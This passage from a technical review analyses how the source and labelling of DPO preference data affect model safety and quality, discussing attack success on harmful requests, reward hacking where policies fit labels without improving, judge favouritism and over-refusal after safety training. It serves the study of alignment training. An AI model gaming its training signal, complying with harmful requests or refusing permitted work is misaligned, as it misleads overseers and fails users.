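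On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long stories, the model scored 56.2% before preference training. Ordinary DPO reached 56.5% at its best setting. SamPO, which removes only the influence of length, reached 57.3%, and removing the influence of style as a whole reached 59.2%. Over three runs, removing style averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so its advantage over SamPO is uncertain. The effect was much larger on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, where 85% of the rejected answers were correct. Ordinary DPO lowered overall accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while removing style raised it to 98.2%. Each AToKE figure comes from a single run, but the same contrast appeared with two other base models.

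This is some of the best evidence that an unplanted style difference can damage quality, and the design resembles a dataset with two fixed authors. But the method both cancels style and stops DPO from penalising correct answers. Dropping the pairs whose rejected answers are correct also stops that penalty, but leaves the style difference in place. When Yamamoto and Kawahara tried this with ordinary DPO, none of nine settings beat the starting score on QuALITY by more than 0.6 points, which suggests that cancelling style matters too.

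They also report that their method falls from 59.2% to 55.8% without the reversed pairs, but the lower figure comes from training at twice the learning rate. The full method scored 56.6% at that rate, so removing the pairs lowered the score by 0.8 points when the learning rate was the same.

Part of what the new method treats as style may also improve the model's answers. After training with this method, the model wrote about 200 words, recalling the relevant parts of the story before answering. After SamPO, it gave only a two-word answer. The reversed pairs reward the model's own way of responding, and recalling the story first may help it choose correctly. If so, some of the gain comes from preserving that way of responding.

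## An experiment on data sources and refusal of harmful requests

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues varied the source of the responses in safety data and measured how often the trained models complied with harmful requests. Models complied least often when they had generated both responses themselves. They complied most often when the chosen response always came from another source and the rejected one was always their own. This is the most direct evidence for the account, but the method of labelling the pairs changed along with the source of the responses.

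### Seven ways to make a pair

The experiment used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Wang and colleagues first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose responses come from Alpaca models of several sizes. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways.

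Four of these recipes compare the responses before labelling them. In the self-generated recipe, the model in training writes several responses, and a reward model labels the best one chosen and the worst one rejected. The peer pool does the same with responses from all six models. The all-model pool adds GPT-4o and four larger open models. The human-labelled recipe uses SafeRLHF's original pairs, in which people had compared the responses.

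The remaining three recipes label responses by their source, without comparing them. The rejected response always comes from the model in training, and the chosen one comes from a larger model, GPT-4o, or the human-preferred responses in SafeRLHF. The SafeRLHF annotators had preferred the chosen response to another SafeRLHF response, and never saw the rejected response it is paired with here.

Wang and colleagues then trained every model with three passes of DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. For the safety test, they gave each trained model the first 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o, given Meta's usage policy, scored each response from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The attack success rate is the percentage of responses that scored 5, so lower is better.

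| Recipe | What decides the label | Llama 3.1 8B | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | reward model | 16 | 1–29 |
| Peer pool | reward model | 26 | 3–45 |
| Human-labelled | people | 27 | 4–41 |
| All-model pool | reward model | 30 | 4–39 |
| Larger model chosen, self rejected | authorship | 50 | 33–69 |
| GPT-4o chosen, self rejected | authorship | 56 | 30–66 |
| Human-chosen, self rejected | authorship | 64 | 31–69 |

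The self-generated recipe had the lowest rate for all six models, and the three recipes at the bottom of the table had the three highest rates. GPT-4o was the judge and tends to favour its own writing, but this bias is unlikely to explain the results, because it should have helped the models that learned from GPT-4o's responses, and they did badly. A second set of runs, with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF, gave the same overall pattern.

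### General abilities

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on UltraFeedback prompts and tested the models on five general benchmarks. Each model's average score differed by at most two points between recipes. They conclude that the problem is specific to safety.

Some benchmark scores differed more between data sources than the averages did. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, the newer Mistral model scored 50% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With self-generated pairs, it scored 39% on TruthfulQA and 43% on MMLU. All six models scored higher on TruthfulQA with GPT-4o's responses than with their own.

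These benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting a learned writing habit, because all five are normally scored as multiple-choice tests. A model could fill its answers with bold type and still pick the right option. Curci and colleagues included tests that require written answers and found that pools ranked by a judge beat single pairs of authors on general tasks. The general benchmarks were run on models trained with UltraFeedback prompts, so they don't show whether the models trained for safety became less useful.

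### Evidence for a shortcut

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the unsafe models had learned to recognise authors. The first is that the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, whereas it fell slowly and remained fairly high with self-generated pairs.

A loss near zero requires a large difference in implicit reward. For a loss of 0.01, the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected one's by about 4.6, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means a difference of 46 between the log ratios. A policy that reaches this loss in a few steps has learned a difference between chosen and rejected responses that is easy to detect in nearly every pair. It has little left to learn from those pairs, because the gradient from each is now about a fiftieth of its initial size.

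However, the policy may have learned something other than style. If every chosen response refused and every rejected one complied, the loss could fall just as quickly because the policy was learning to refuse. But that should have made the policy safer, so any explanation has to account for both the low loss and the high attack success.

A model can also fit preference pairs quickly without behaving better when all the responses come from one author. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 (2026)* describes attempts to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the model itself generated the preference pairs. DPO reached almost perfect accuracy on them, but the model's freely written responses did not change. The report attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. As in the experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, the model had learned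 to rank responses without learning to produce the better ones.

The second piece of evidence is separability, or how accurately a simple classifier can tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to output 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones. The two groups of scores hardly overlapped when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but overlapped much more with self-generated pairs.

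They then plotted the classifier's loss against attack success for the six models and the various recipes. Attack success was high where the classifier separated the responses almost perfectly, lowest at moderate separability, and somewhat higher again where the responses were hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that very separable pairs encourage models to learn shortcuts, while hard-to-separate pairs may differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels.

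This is plausible, but the plot is weak evidence for it. An explanation in which both low and high separability can do harm fits many patterns, unless something other than the safety results determines where the middle should be. High separability is also not a fault in itself, since clear refusals and harmful answers use different words. The classifier's results don't show which differences the policy used. If the highly separable datasets come mainly from the three recipes that label responses by who wrote them, as one would expect, the plot can't distinguish the effect of separability from the effect of never comparing the responses.

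### Three controls that changed little

Wang and colleagues looked for the shortcut by altering the pairs in which a human-chosen response was always preferred to the model's own. With the unaltered pairs, the attack success rate was 51%, the same as for Llama 2 7B.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| Average lengths matched | 49 |
| Formatting cleaned | 60 |
| Relevance scores matched | 53 |

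The models' own responses to SafeRLHF prompts were much longer than the human-chosen ones, so a policy could have lowered the loss simply by preferring short answers. Matching the average lengths made almost no difference, although individual pairs could still differ in length.

For the second control, Wang and colleagues deleted leftover input markers, speaker labels and list symbols. Attack success rose by nine points, but with 100 requests a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. For the third, they had GPT-4 rate how well each response addressed its prompt and kept only pairs in which both responses had the same rating.

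So the experiment did not identify any artefact. Wang and colleagues conclude that more complex, hidden factors are at work. They could be right, because the controls did not change word choice, which was enough for Sun and colleagues' classifier to recognise most authors. But the controls would also have failed if the cause were not style at all. Measuring separability again after each change would at least have shown whether the pairs had become harder to tell apart.

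### The labels changed along with the authors

A comparison of two recipes suggests another cause. The human-labelled pairs and the pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses have the same prompts and chosen responses, and differ only in the rejected responses. Yet the average attack success rate over the six models is 25.7% with the first recipe and 56.5% with the second.

Replacing the rejected responses with the models' own means that chosen and rejected responses consistently come from different sources, and Wang and colleagues favour this difference as the explanation. But it also means that nobody checks whether the rejected response is worse. The models had already had some safety training, so some of their responses were probably refusals, which this recipe marks as rejected.

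Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful prompts before DPO and GPT-4o refuses 90%, independently of each other. If GPT-4o's response is always chosen, then:

- in 36% of pairs, a refusal beats a harmful answer;
- in 54%, one refusal beats another;
- in 6%, a harmful answer beats a refusal;
- in 4%, one harmful answer beats another.

Only the first group clearly teaches the model to refuse. In the second and largest group, DPO teaches the model to prefer GPT-4o's refusals to its own. Yamamoto and Kawahara had the same problem with factual questions.

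Now suppose the model instead writes four independent responses to each prompt, and a reward model always prefers refusals. The best response is a refusal unless all four are harmful, which happens in $0.4^4 \approx 3\%$ of cases. The worst is a refusal only if all four are refusals, which happens in $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$. In the other 84% of pairs, a refusal beats a harmful answer, compared with 36% before. The self-generated data therefore gives a much stronger training signal for refusing, even if style plays no part.

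Wang and colleagues describe variants that would help to separate the two causes, but their tables contain no results for them. The model in training and either GPT-4o or a larger model would still write the responses, but a reward model would select the best and the worst. If attack success stayed high, the more likely cause would be that different models wrote the responses, and if it fell to the level of the self-generated recipe, the more likely cause would be the labels.

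The pools provide some evidence. The all-model pool included responses from GPT-4o and the larger models, and a reward model chose the labels. The average attack success rate with this pool was 22.2%, compared with 53.8% when GPT-4o's response always won and 54.8% when a larger model's did. Having more sources did not make the results worse either. The peer pool had fewer and weaker sources, but it averaged 28.3% and did worse than the all-model pool for four of the six models.

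The fairest test of authorship in the experiment compares self-generated pairs with the two pools, because a reward model labels the pairs in all three. Self-generated pairs averaged 14.3%, which is 7.9 points better than the all-model pool and 14.0 points better than the peer pool. These advantages still need explaining, but they are far smaller than the gap of about 40 points between self-generated pairs and pairs labelled by authorship.

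Even this smaller advantage has two possible explanations. A policy might learn the difference between authors in a pool, or it might learn less from text that it would rarely have written itself. Wang and colleagues say that the ranking of the recipes depends on how similar the data is to the model's own output, which is closer to the second explanation. One could distinguish the two by having a single other model write both responses in every pair, so that the author is the same but the text is still unlike the policy's own. None of the seven recipes does this.

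### How far to trust the safety test

Wang and colleagues also report a keyword measure, which counts a response as a successful attack if it contains no stock refusal phrases. The results for the best recipes differ on this measure.

| Model | Self-generated, GPT-4o judge | All-model pool, GPT-4o judge | Self-generated, keywords | All-model pool, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 25 | 66 | 42 |
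| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 30 | 43 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 28 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3 | 5 | 68 | 12 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27 | 30 | 61 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 39 | 59 | 56 |

Self-generated pairs were better for all six models when judged by GPT-4o, but the all-model pool was better for five and tied for the sixth when measured by keywords. The keyword measure is cruder, and a difference in phrasing could explain much of the reversal. In examples from Llama 2, the version trained on the all-model pool began its refusal with "Sorry, but I can't", while the version trained on Llama 2's own responses said that the instruction was not appropriate for the platform.

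However, phrasing can't fully explain the results in every case. After training on human-labelled pairs, the older Mistral model had an attack success rate of 4% when judged by GPT-4o and 90% when judged by keywords. It seems to have given many responses that were neither recognisable refusals nor very harmful. GPT-4o's threshold also affects the success rate, because a response that scored 4 does not count as a success. Self-generated pairs still have the best average score for every model, but their lead over the next-best recipe is only 0.02 points for the newer Mistral model and 0.07 for Qwen2.

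With 100 requests per test, some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. For Llama 3.1, the 95% confidence intervals are about 10% to 24% for the self-generated rate of 16%, and about 18% to 35% for the peer pool's rate of 26%. The same advantage for self-generated pairs appears across six models, which makes it more credible than any single comparison would. The gaps between self-generated pairs and the three recipes that label by authorship are much too large to be sampling error, though they could vary with the random seed used in training.

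The choice of test requests also matters, because AdvBench can miss a loss of safety that other tests detect. *Similar Models Learn Differently (2026)* measured how much refusal rates fell after DPO on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, which collects votes on responses from many models. For a model whose last stage of pretraining used web text, the refusal rate fell by 1.6 points on AdvBench, 10.2 on BeaverTails and 15.5 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. These figures are averages over three training seeds, and the results varied by less than a point between seeds.

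Two more measurements would have made the safety results easier to interpret. The first is the attack success rate before DPO. Without it, we can't tell whether the worst recipes made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer. The second is how often the trained models refused harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on this test.

None of the recipes tests on-policy RLHF either, because even the self-generated pairs stayed fixed during training. The result is evidence for using a model's own responses, with or without reinforcement learning.

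### Later studies of safety data

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison. The closest partial replication is in *Index SLM Technical Report*, which describes two ways of teaching a 1.9-billion-parameter model to refuse. In both, the rejected response was the model's ordinary answer. The chosen response was either a refusal written by a person or one the model produced when given a system prompt to refuse. The developers adopted the model's own refusals because training on the human-written ones made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities.

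This supports Wang and colleagues' advice to use self-generated data, but here the model failed in the opposite direction, by refusing too much, which their test would have counted as a success. The developers' explanation is that the human-written refusals were very improbable under the starting model, meaning that the data were too far from the policy. But the refusals also differed in content. In the printed example, a request for help with a computer virus, the human-written refusal is a generic apology, while the model's own refusal explains the harm and offers advice on protecting a computer. The report gives no figures for the comparison.

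Preference data can also improve safety when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. In *Safety Is Not Universal (2026)*, the chosen responses were refusals by Google's Gemini, and the rejected ones were harmful outputs from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model being trained. The share of attacks that the Llama model resisted rose from 32% to 73% on about 2,000 prompts concerning a demographic group absent from the training data, and from 6% to 39% on a type of attack absent from training.

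The sources of the chosen and rejected responses were as easy to tell apart as in Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o recipe, and the chosen response always came from the same source. The important difference is that every chosen response was a successful refusal and every rejected one was harmful, so no refusal was preferred over another. That fits the explanation based on labels, but the model may also have learned some of Gemini's style, and a higher rate of resistance could again include unnecessary refusals.

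Another way to keep style from dominating is to take the chosen and rejected responses from models that differ in little except safety. *QA-LIGN (2025)* trained a DPO baseline on pairs in which the chosen response always came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the rejected response always came from an uncensored variant of the same model. *QA-LIGN* also notes that smaller training batches might make the model safer but would make it considerably less helpful with innocuous prompts, which is another reason to measure both safety and helpfulness.

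Safety can change greatly even when the responses come from the same sources and keep the same labels. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2025)* trained models on SafeRLHF pairs, with the safer response as the chosen one, and tested them on AdvBench. With ordinary DPO, Mistral 7B responded safely to 45.2% of requests and Llama 3 8B to 78.3%. Cutting both responses in each pair to the length of the shorter one raised these figures to 82.1% and 87.3%. The paper's explanation is that a refusal usually differs from a harmful answer in its opening words, so training should concentrate there. But the cut also removes the length difference within every pair, whereas matching average lengths does not. Wang and colleagues' length control may therefore have been too weak to rule out length as a cause.

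The effect of DPO also depends on how the model was trained beforehand. Xu, Fu and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF after fine-tuning it only on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The share of safe responses rose from 41.6% to 55.4%. When they first fine-tuned the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses, the share after DPO was 16.4 points higher. They attribute the gain to a smaller mismatch between the model and the preference data, though the extra fine-tuning also taught safe behaviour directly. In another variant, they repeatedly collected new pairs from the model itself, and DPO reached a safety rate comparable with PPO's.

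Developers have recently adopted recipes much like the self-generated one. For *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report (2026)*, each model wrote four responses to every safety prompt, and a judge scored them from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, but only if the highest score was above 3 and at least one point more than the lowest. This filter removes pairs in which both responses are harmful or equally safe. *When Do Model Internals Help? (2026)* also found that DPO gave stronger results with filtered pairs of contrasting responses than with the original preference data.

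To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of who wrote the text, an experiment must change only one of them. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations (2026)* does this to answer a different question. It trains Gemma 4 12B on the same pairs under two sets of labels, with the same five random seeds for each, and measures refusals of both toxic and benign prompts. Using this design on Wang and colleagues' pairs would show how much of the harm disappears when a reward model corrects the labels but the text stays the same.

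## Experiments comparing one pair of generators with a pool

If policies learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of how good it is, training should go worst when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Geng and colleagues built such a dataset with two small models. It worked as well as one of the best open datasets, which used a pool of much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge. Curci and colleagues later tried the same approach with other models, and it mostly failed.

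### Preferring one weak model to a weaker one

Geng and colleagues set out to match the dataset from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training chat models. Tülu 3's developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts from a pool that included models with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used Qwen 2.5 3B to write all the new chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write all the rejected ones, without checking which were better. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it could already write something as good as either.

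| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3 pool, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The policy can't have reached an average of 63.4 by imitating Qwen 2.5 3B, which averages 57.5 on these benchmarks. The average still rises by about 4.4 points without AlpacaEval 2, which had the biggest gain and where style could matter because a judge compares responses. Accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose from 76.0% to 83.4%.

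This is a problem for the account because every label in the dataset depends only on which generator wrote the response. In the log-linear model, any average difference in habit between the two generators would then gain weight. The policy may well have learned some of Qwen's habits, but it still improved. Some of the habits were also useful. In a sample of the pairs, Geng and colleagues found that the 3B model sometimes gave more detail, or reasoned step by step where the 1.5B model gave a bare answer.

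They also built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate each model's responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the difference between the two models' ratings until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although it used a judge and responses from many models. Only two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the policy worse than it started. Geng and colleagues suggest that when even the rejected responses are much better than the policy's own, DPO teaches it to avoid good behaviour.

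### Why errors need not win

Geng and colleagues prove that the method can work in logistic regression. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers, $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\big\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\big\rangle$$

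Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student make with the correct direction. Each $e$ represents a model's errors, and is the part of the model perpendicular to the correct direction, scaled to length one. If the teachers' errors are random, they are nearly perpendicular to the student's in a space with many dimensions, so the right-hand side is close to zero and any lead in accuracy is enough.

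However, the improvement doesn't last if training continues. For a student with 79.5% accuracy and teachers with 70.5% and 63.1%, whose errors are all perpendicular to one another, training raises the student's expected accuracy to at most 79.6%, then lowers it towards 55%. It falls because the difference between the teachers consists mostly of their errors, which would include differences in writing habits. The theorem is therefore compatible with the damage that Curci and colleagues describe, and under it the length of training matters.

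### Single pairs for reasoning models

*Olmo 3* applied the method to models that reason at length before answering. A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 before preference training. Fine-tuning it on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO that paired those responses with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B raised it to 72.9. Most of the gain came in mathematics and code. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3. However, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

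*Olmo 3* has no judged pool of reasoning responses to compare with these pairs. For the version of the model that answers without long reasoning, the developers combined single-pair data with judged data from a pool, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. They also found that DPO worked well only when stopped early, as the theorem would suggest.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, varied the gap in capability between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected solutions. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems, using the small model s1-3B for every rejected solution and progressively stronger models for the chosen ones. As the gap widened, scores in mathematics hardly changed, but scores in science and code improved steadily. A judge also rated the reasoning on a five-point scale, and the chosen solutions' average lead in step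 coherence (whether each step follows from the last) grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. A wider gap probably also makes the generators easier to tell apart, so scores should have fallen if the main effect of training was to teach the model to recognise them. But the difference in quality grew too, and its benefit may have outweighed any harm from the generators being easier to recognise.

In another test, Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B on four kinds of solution pair from the same 3,500 problems. Nemotron-4B wrote both solutions in every pair, so authorship could not serve as a clue. Accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when a correct solution was preferred to an incorrect one. It also rose when both were correct, when both were incorrect (to 71.9%, the smallest gain), and even when an incorrect solution was preferred to a correct one.

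Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the answer. That can't easily explain the last result, since incorrect solutions should on average contain worse reasoning. DPO may have a small general benefit here that doesn't depend on the labels, or one-point differences may be noise. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in a similar control, the policy got worse by only 0.7 points. A gain of a point or two after training on a single pair of generators is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned the intended preference.

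Lee and colleagues also found that the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as all 16,500. A random subset of the same size would have been a useful comparison, because Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from part of their data than from all of it.

### Single pairs that did not help

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts and replaced all the responses with those of two models from one family, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. They tested five such pairs of models.

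For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the original data was designed for, the judged pool raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. Four other models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The table shows these results alongside the length differences in each dataset, with the mean over the four other models in the last column.

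| Data | Chosen response longer | Median difference, characters | OLMo2-1B-SFT | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pool | 55% | 64 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

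Length doesn't explain the results, even though always picking the longer response would predict more than 80% of the labels in the Qwen and Gemma data. The OLMo pairs have almost no difference in length, but OLMo2-1B-SFT still got worse when trained on them, while it improved slightly with the Qwen pairs. Curci and colleagues also used a loss that corrects for length, which makes length less useful as a shortcut.

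They therefore looked for other stylistic differences. They described responses to GSM8K problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold type, numbered lists, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, and guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length and 100% for a second pair, picked to show how extreme the problem can get. So formatting alone distinguishes the two generators in each pair. But Curci and colleagues report no AUROC for the judged pool and measured only mathematics answers, so the classifiers don't show that formatting caused the difference in benchmark scores.

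Curci and colleagues also compared reward accuracy during training, which is the share of preference pairs in which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. It differed by about 27% between the two kinds of data, and data from a single pair of generators was much easier to fit. They call this reward hacking because the policy fitted the labels better without improving on the benchmarks. They reason that the prompts and the underlying difference in quality were the same in both cases, so the extra accuracy must come from other signals.

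The prompts were the same, but every response was new, so the difference in quality between responses also changed. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B are much further apart in ability than two neighbours in a judge's ranking may be, and a judge's labels also contain errors that a policy can't predict. Both would make the judged pool harder to fit even if style played no part. Neither explains why a policy that had learned to prefer a far stronger model's answers hardly improved.

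### More authors without a judge

Curci and colleagues acknowledge that changing the style features directly would give better causal evidence, but consider it impractical for such a varied dataset. Instead they increased the number of generators to nine and still labelled responses by which model wrote them. They sorted the models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and the coding benchmark MBPP, and always labelled the response from the higher tier as preferred.

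This improved the average score of three of the four models more than the average single pair did. Qwen2 1.5B's gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points, Gemma 2 2B's from 0.82 to 2.00, and Qwen1.5 4B's from 0.15 to 0.54, while Mistral 7B's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The mean gain was 1.0 points, compared with 0.4 for single pairs and 2.5 for the judged pool.

Almost all of this improvement came from IFEval, where the mean gain was 6.6 points with nine authors and 1.5 with single pairs. On the other six benchmarks together, it was 0.1 with nine authors and 0.2 with single pairs. If the extra authors had made models rely less on style in general, the gains would probably have appeared on more benchmarks.

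The choice of models could also explain the improvement. IFEval, which tests instruction-following, was one of the benchmarks used to rank the models, and those in the bottom tier did badly on it. Qwen2 0.5B scored 16% and Yi 6B 26%, while the top tier scored 71% to 77%. The two Gemma models in the single pair scored 77% and 73%. The data from nine models therefore contained a much clearer contrast between good and bad instruction-following than the data from the pair. Curci and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity and regard the ranking as only a way to order the responses, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the ranking.

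A smaller test in their appendix comes closer to doing so. It mixes seven models from the original single pairs. Three always write the chosen responses and four always write the rejected ones. The mean gain was 0.7 points, about 0.2 more than with single pairs. Solving one more HumanEval problem raises the score on that coding benchmark by 0.6 points, so a difference this small in the average could easily be noise.

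The judged pool did much better, and gained 1.4 points on average on the six benchmarks other than IFEval, so its advantage is harder to dismiss. But the pool differs from the nine-author data in using a judge as well as in its responses. The judge can reject a strong model's bad answer, which labelling by tier cannot do.

### Why the two groups disagree

The results conflict most sharply for the OLMo 2 models, because both groups compared a single pair with the judged data made for the model they trained. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, OLMo-2-7B-SFT improved from 50.0 to 55.0 when trained to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to those of the 1.5B model, and to 54.8 when trained on the judged pool. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the disagreement, because on the four benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used for OLMo2-1B-SFT, the 7B model gained an average of 6.1 points from the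 single pair and 7.0 from the judged pool.

The choice of generators does not seem sufficient either. Curci and colleagues did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, but they did test Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the pair that produced a gain of 2.6 points in *Olmo 3*. In their version, which had long reasoning switched off, the pair improved OLMo2-1B-SFT by 0.7 points.

The strength of the rejected responses might partly explain the result for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which scores 52% on GSM8K. In the three pairs that made it worse, the rejected responses came from models that score at least 67%, much as in the failed pairings with Qwen 2.5 72B. In the two pairs that helped slightly, they came from Qwen3 0.6B. But the other four models also score below 67%, and they did no worse with the OLMo and Gemma pairs than with the Qwen pairs.

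The amount of training also differed. Geng and colleagues made one pass over 100,000 to 265,000 pairs in batches of 32, or roughly 3,000 to 8,000 updates. Curci and colleagues made 1,000 updates with batches of 128. Both used a version of Adam, an optimiser whose step size depends mostly on the learning rate rather than the size of the gradient. At the same learning rate, the weights of Geng and colleagues' models could therefore move several times as far. Curci and colleagues often got their best single-pair results at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, which is within the range that Geng and colleagues searched, so the policies Curci and colleagues trained may have changed very little. This would be consistent with an average effect close to zero.

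However, higher learning rates made the single-pair policies worse, sometimes worse than before training, so Curci and colleagues searched lower rates for this data. They take this sensitivity as further evidence of a shortcut. It could also be the effect that Geng and colleagues describe in theory, where the teachers' errors dominate if the student moves too far. Neither group reports how far its policies moved from their starting points.

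How the teams chose among their runs probably matters less. Curci and colleagues chose their settings on separate benchmarks. Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, then five random seeds, and don't describe using separate benchmarks to choose among them. Picking the best of many runs inflates a score, but is unlikely to do so by five or six points, and the Tülu 3 developers also picked their best seed.

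The remaining possible explanation is the policy itself. A 1B model may rely more on surface features than a 7B one because it is worse at recognising quality. Curci and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all three did better when trained on the judged pool than on pairs preferring Qwen3 4B over 0.6B. But these were finished chat models with less left to learn, and the judged pool improved them by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. Nobody has trained OLMo2-1B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT on the same single-pair data with the same settings.

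### Judges also have preferences about style

The argument for a judged pool depends on the judge responding only to quality, but Curci and colleagues themselves mention that length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own text can sway a judge.

In a relabelling experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the size rule with GPT-4o's labels for the responses of Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2 than the policy trained on the size rule, and scored lower because the benchmark corrects for length. Geng and colleagues suspect that the GPT-4o-labelled policy had learned the judge's preference for long answers. GPT-4o's labels introduced more of a length artefact than labels based on authorship did.

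Judges can also favour particular generators. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these students against each other. For each pair of judges, Li and colleagues measured the percentage by which a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' ratings of that student. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

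With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score depends on disagreement, so two judges with the same stylistic preferences would get zero however strong those preferences were. The −0.1% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o and Llama are neutral.

The effect also appears when the judge is only related to the model that wrote the data. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% with the more distant relatives GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

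Style explains part of this favouritism. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' responses while keeping their content. For GPT and Gemini, removing stylistic features lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either rewrite lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The judges could not reliably say which responses came from their own students, so they seem to favour familiar features without recognising the source. A trained classifier, however, identified the student with 82.4% accuracy.

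These students learned by imitating complete responses. In a version closer to a judged pool, the large models only labelled pairs, the students learned from those labels through DPO, and the score was 5.2%. Labels alone may therefore pass on some of a judge's preferences, but much less than imitation does.

A bias of this kind weakens the case for pools but does not refute it. Suppose two equally good models use headings in 70% and 30% of their responses, and a judge related to the first prefers its response 60% of the time. The propensity gap is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, so headings predict the label with 54% accuracy, compared with 70% (a gap of 0.4) if the first model always won. Leakage is also unlikely to have inflated the judged pool's results in Curci and colleagues' experiment, because none of their benchmarks uses a judge.

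### The number of authors, or their link to the label

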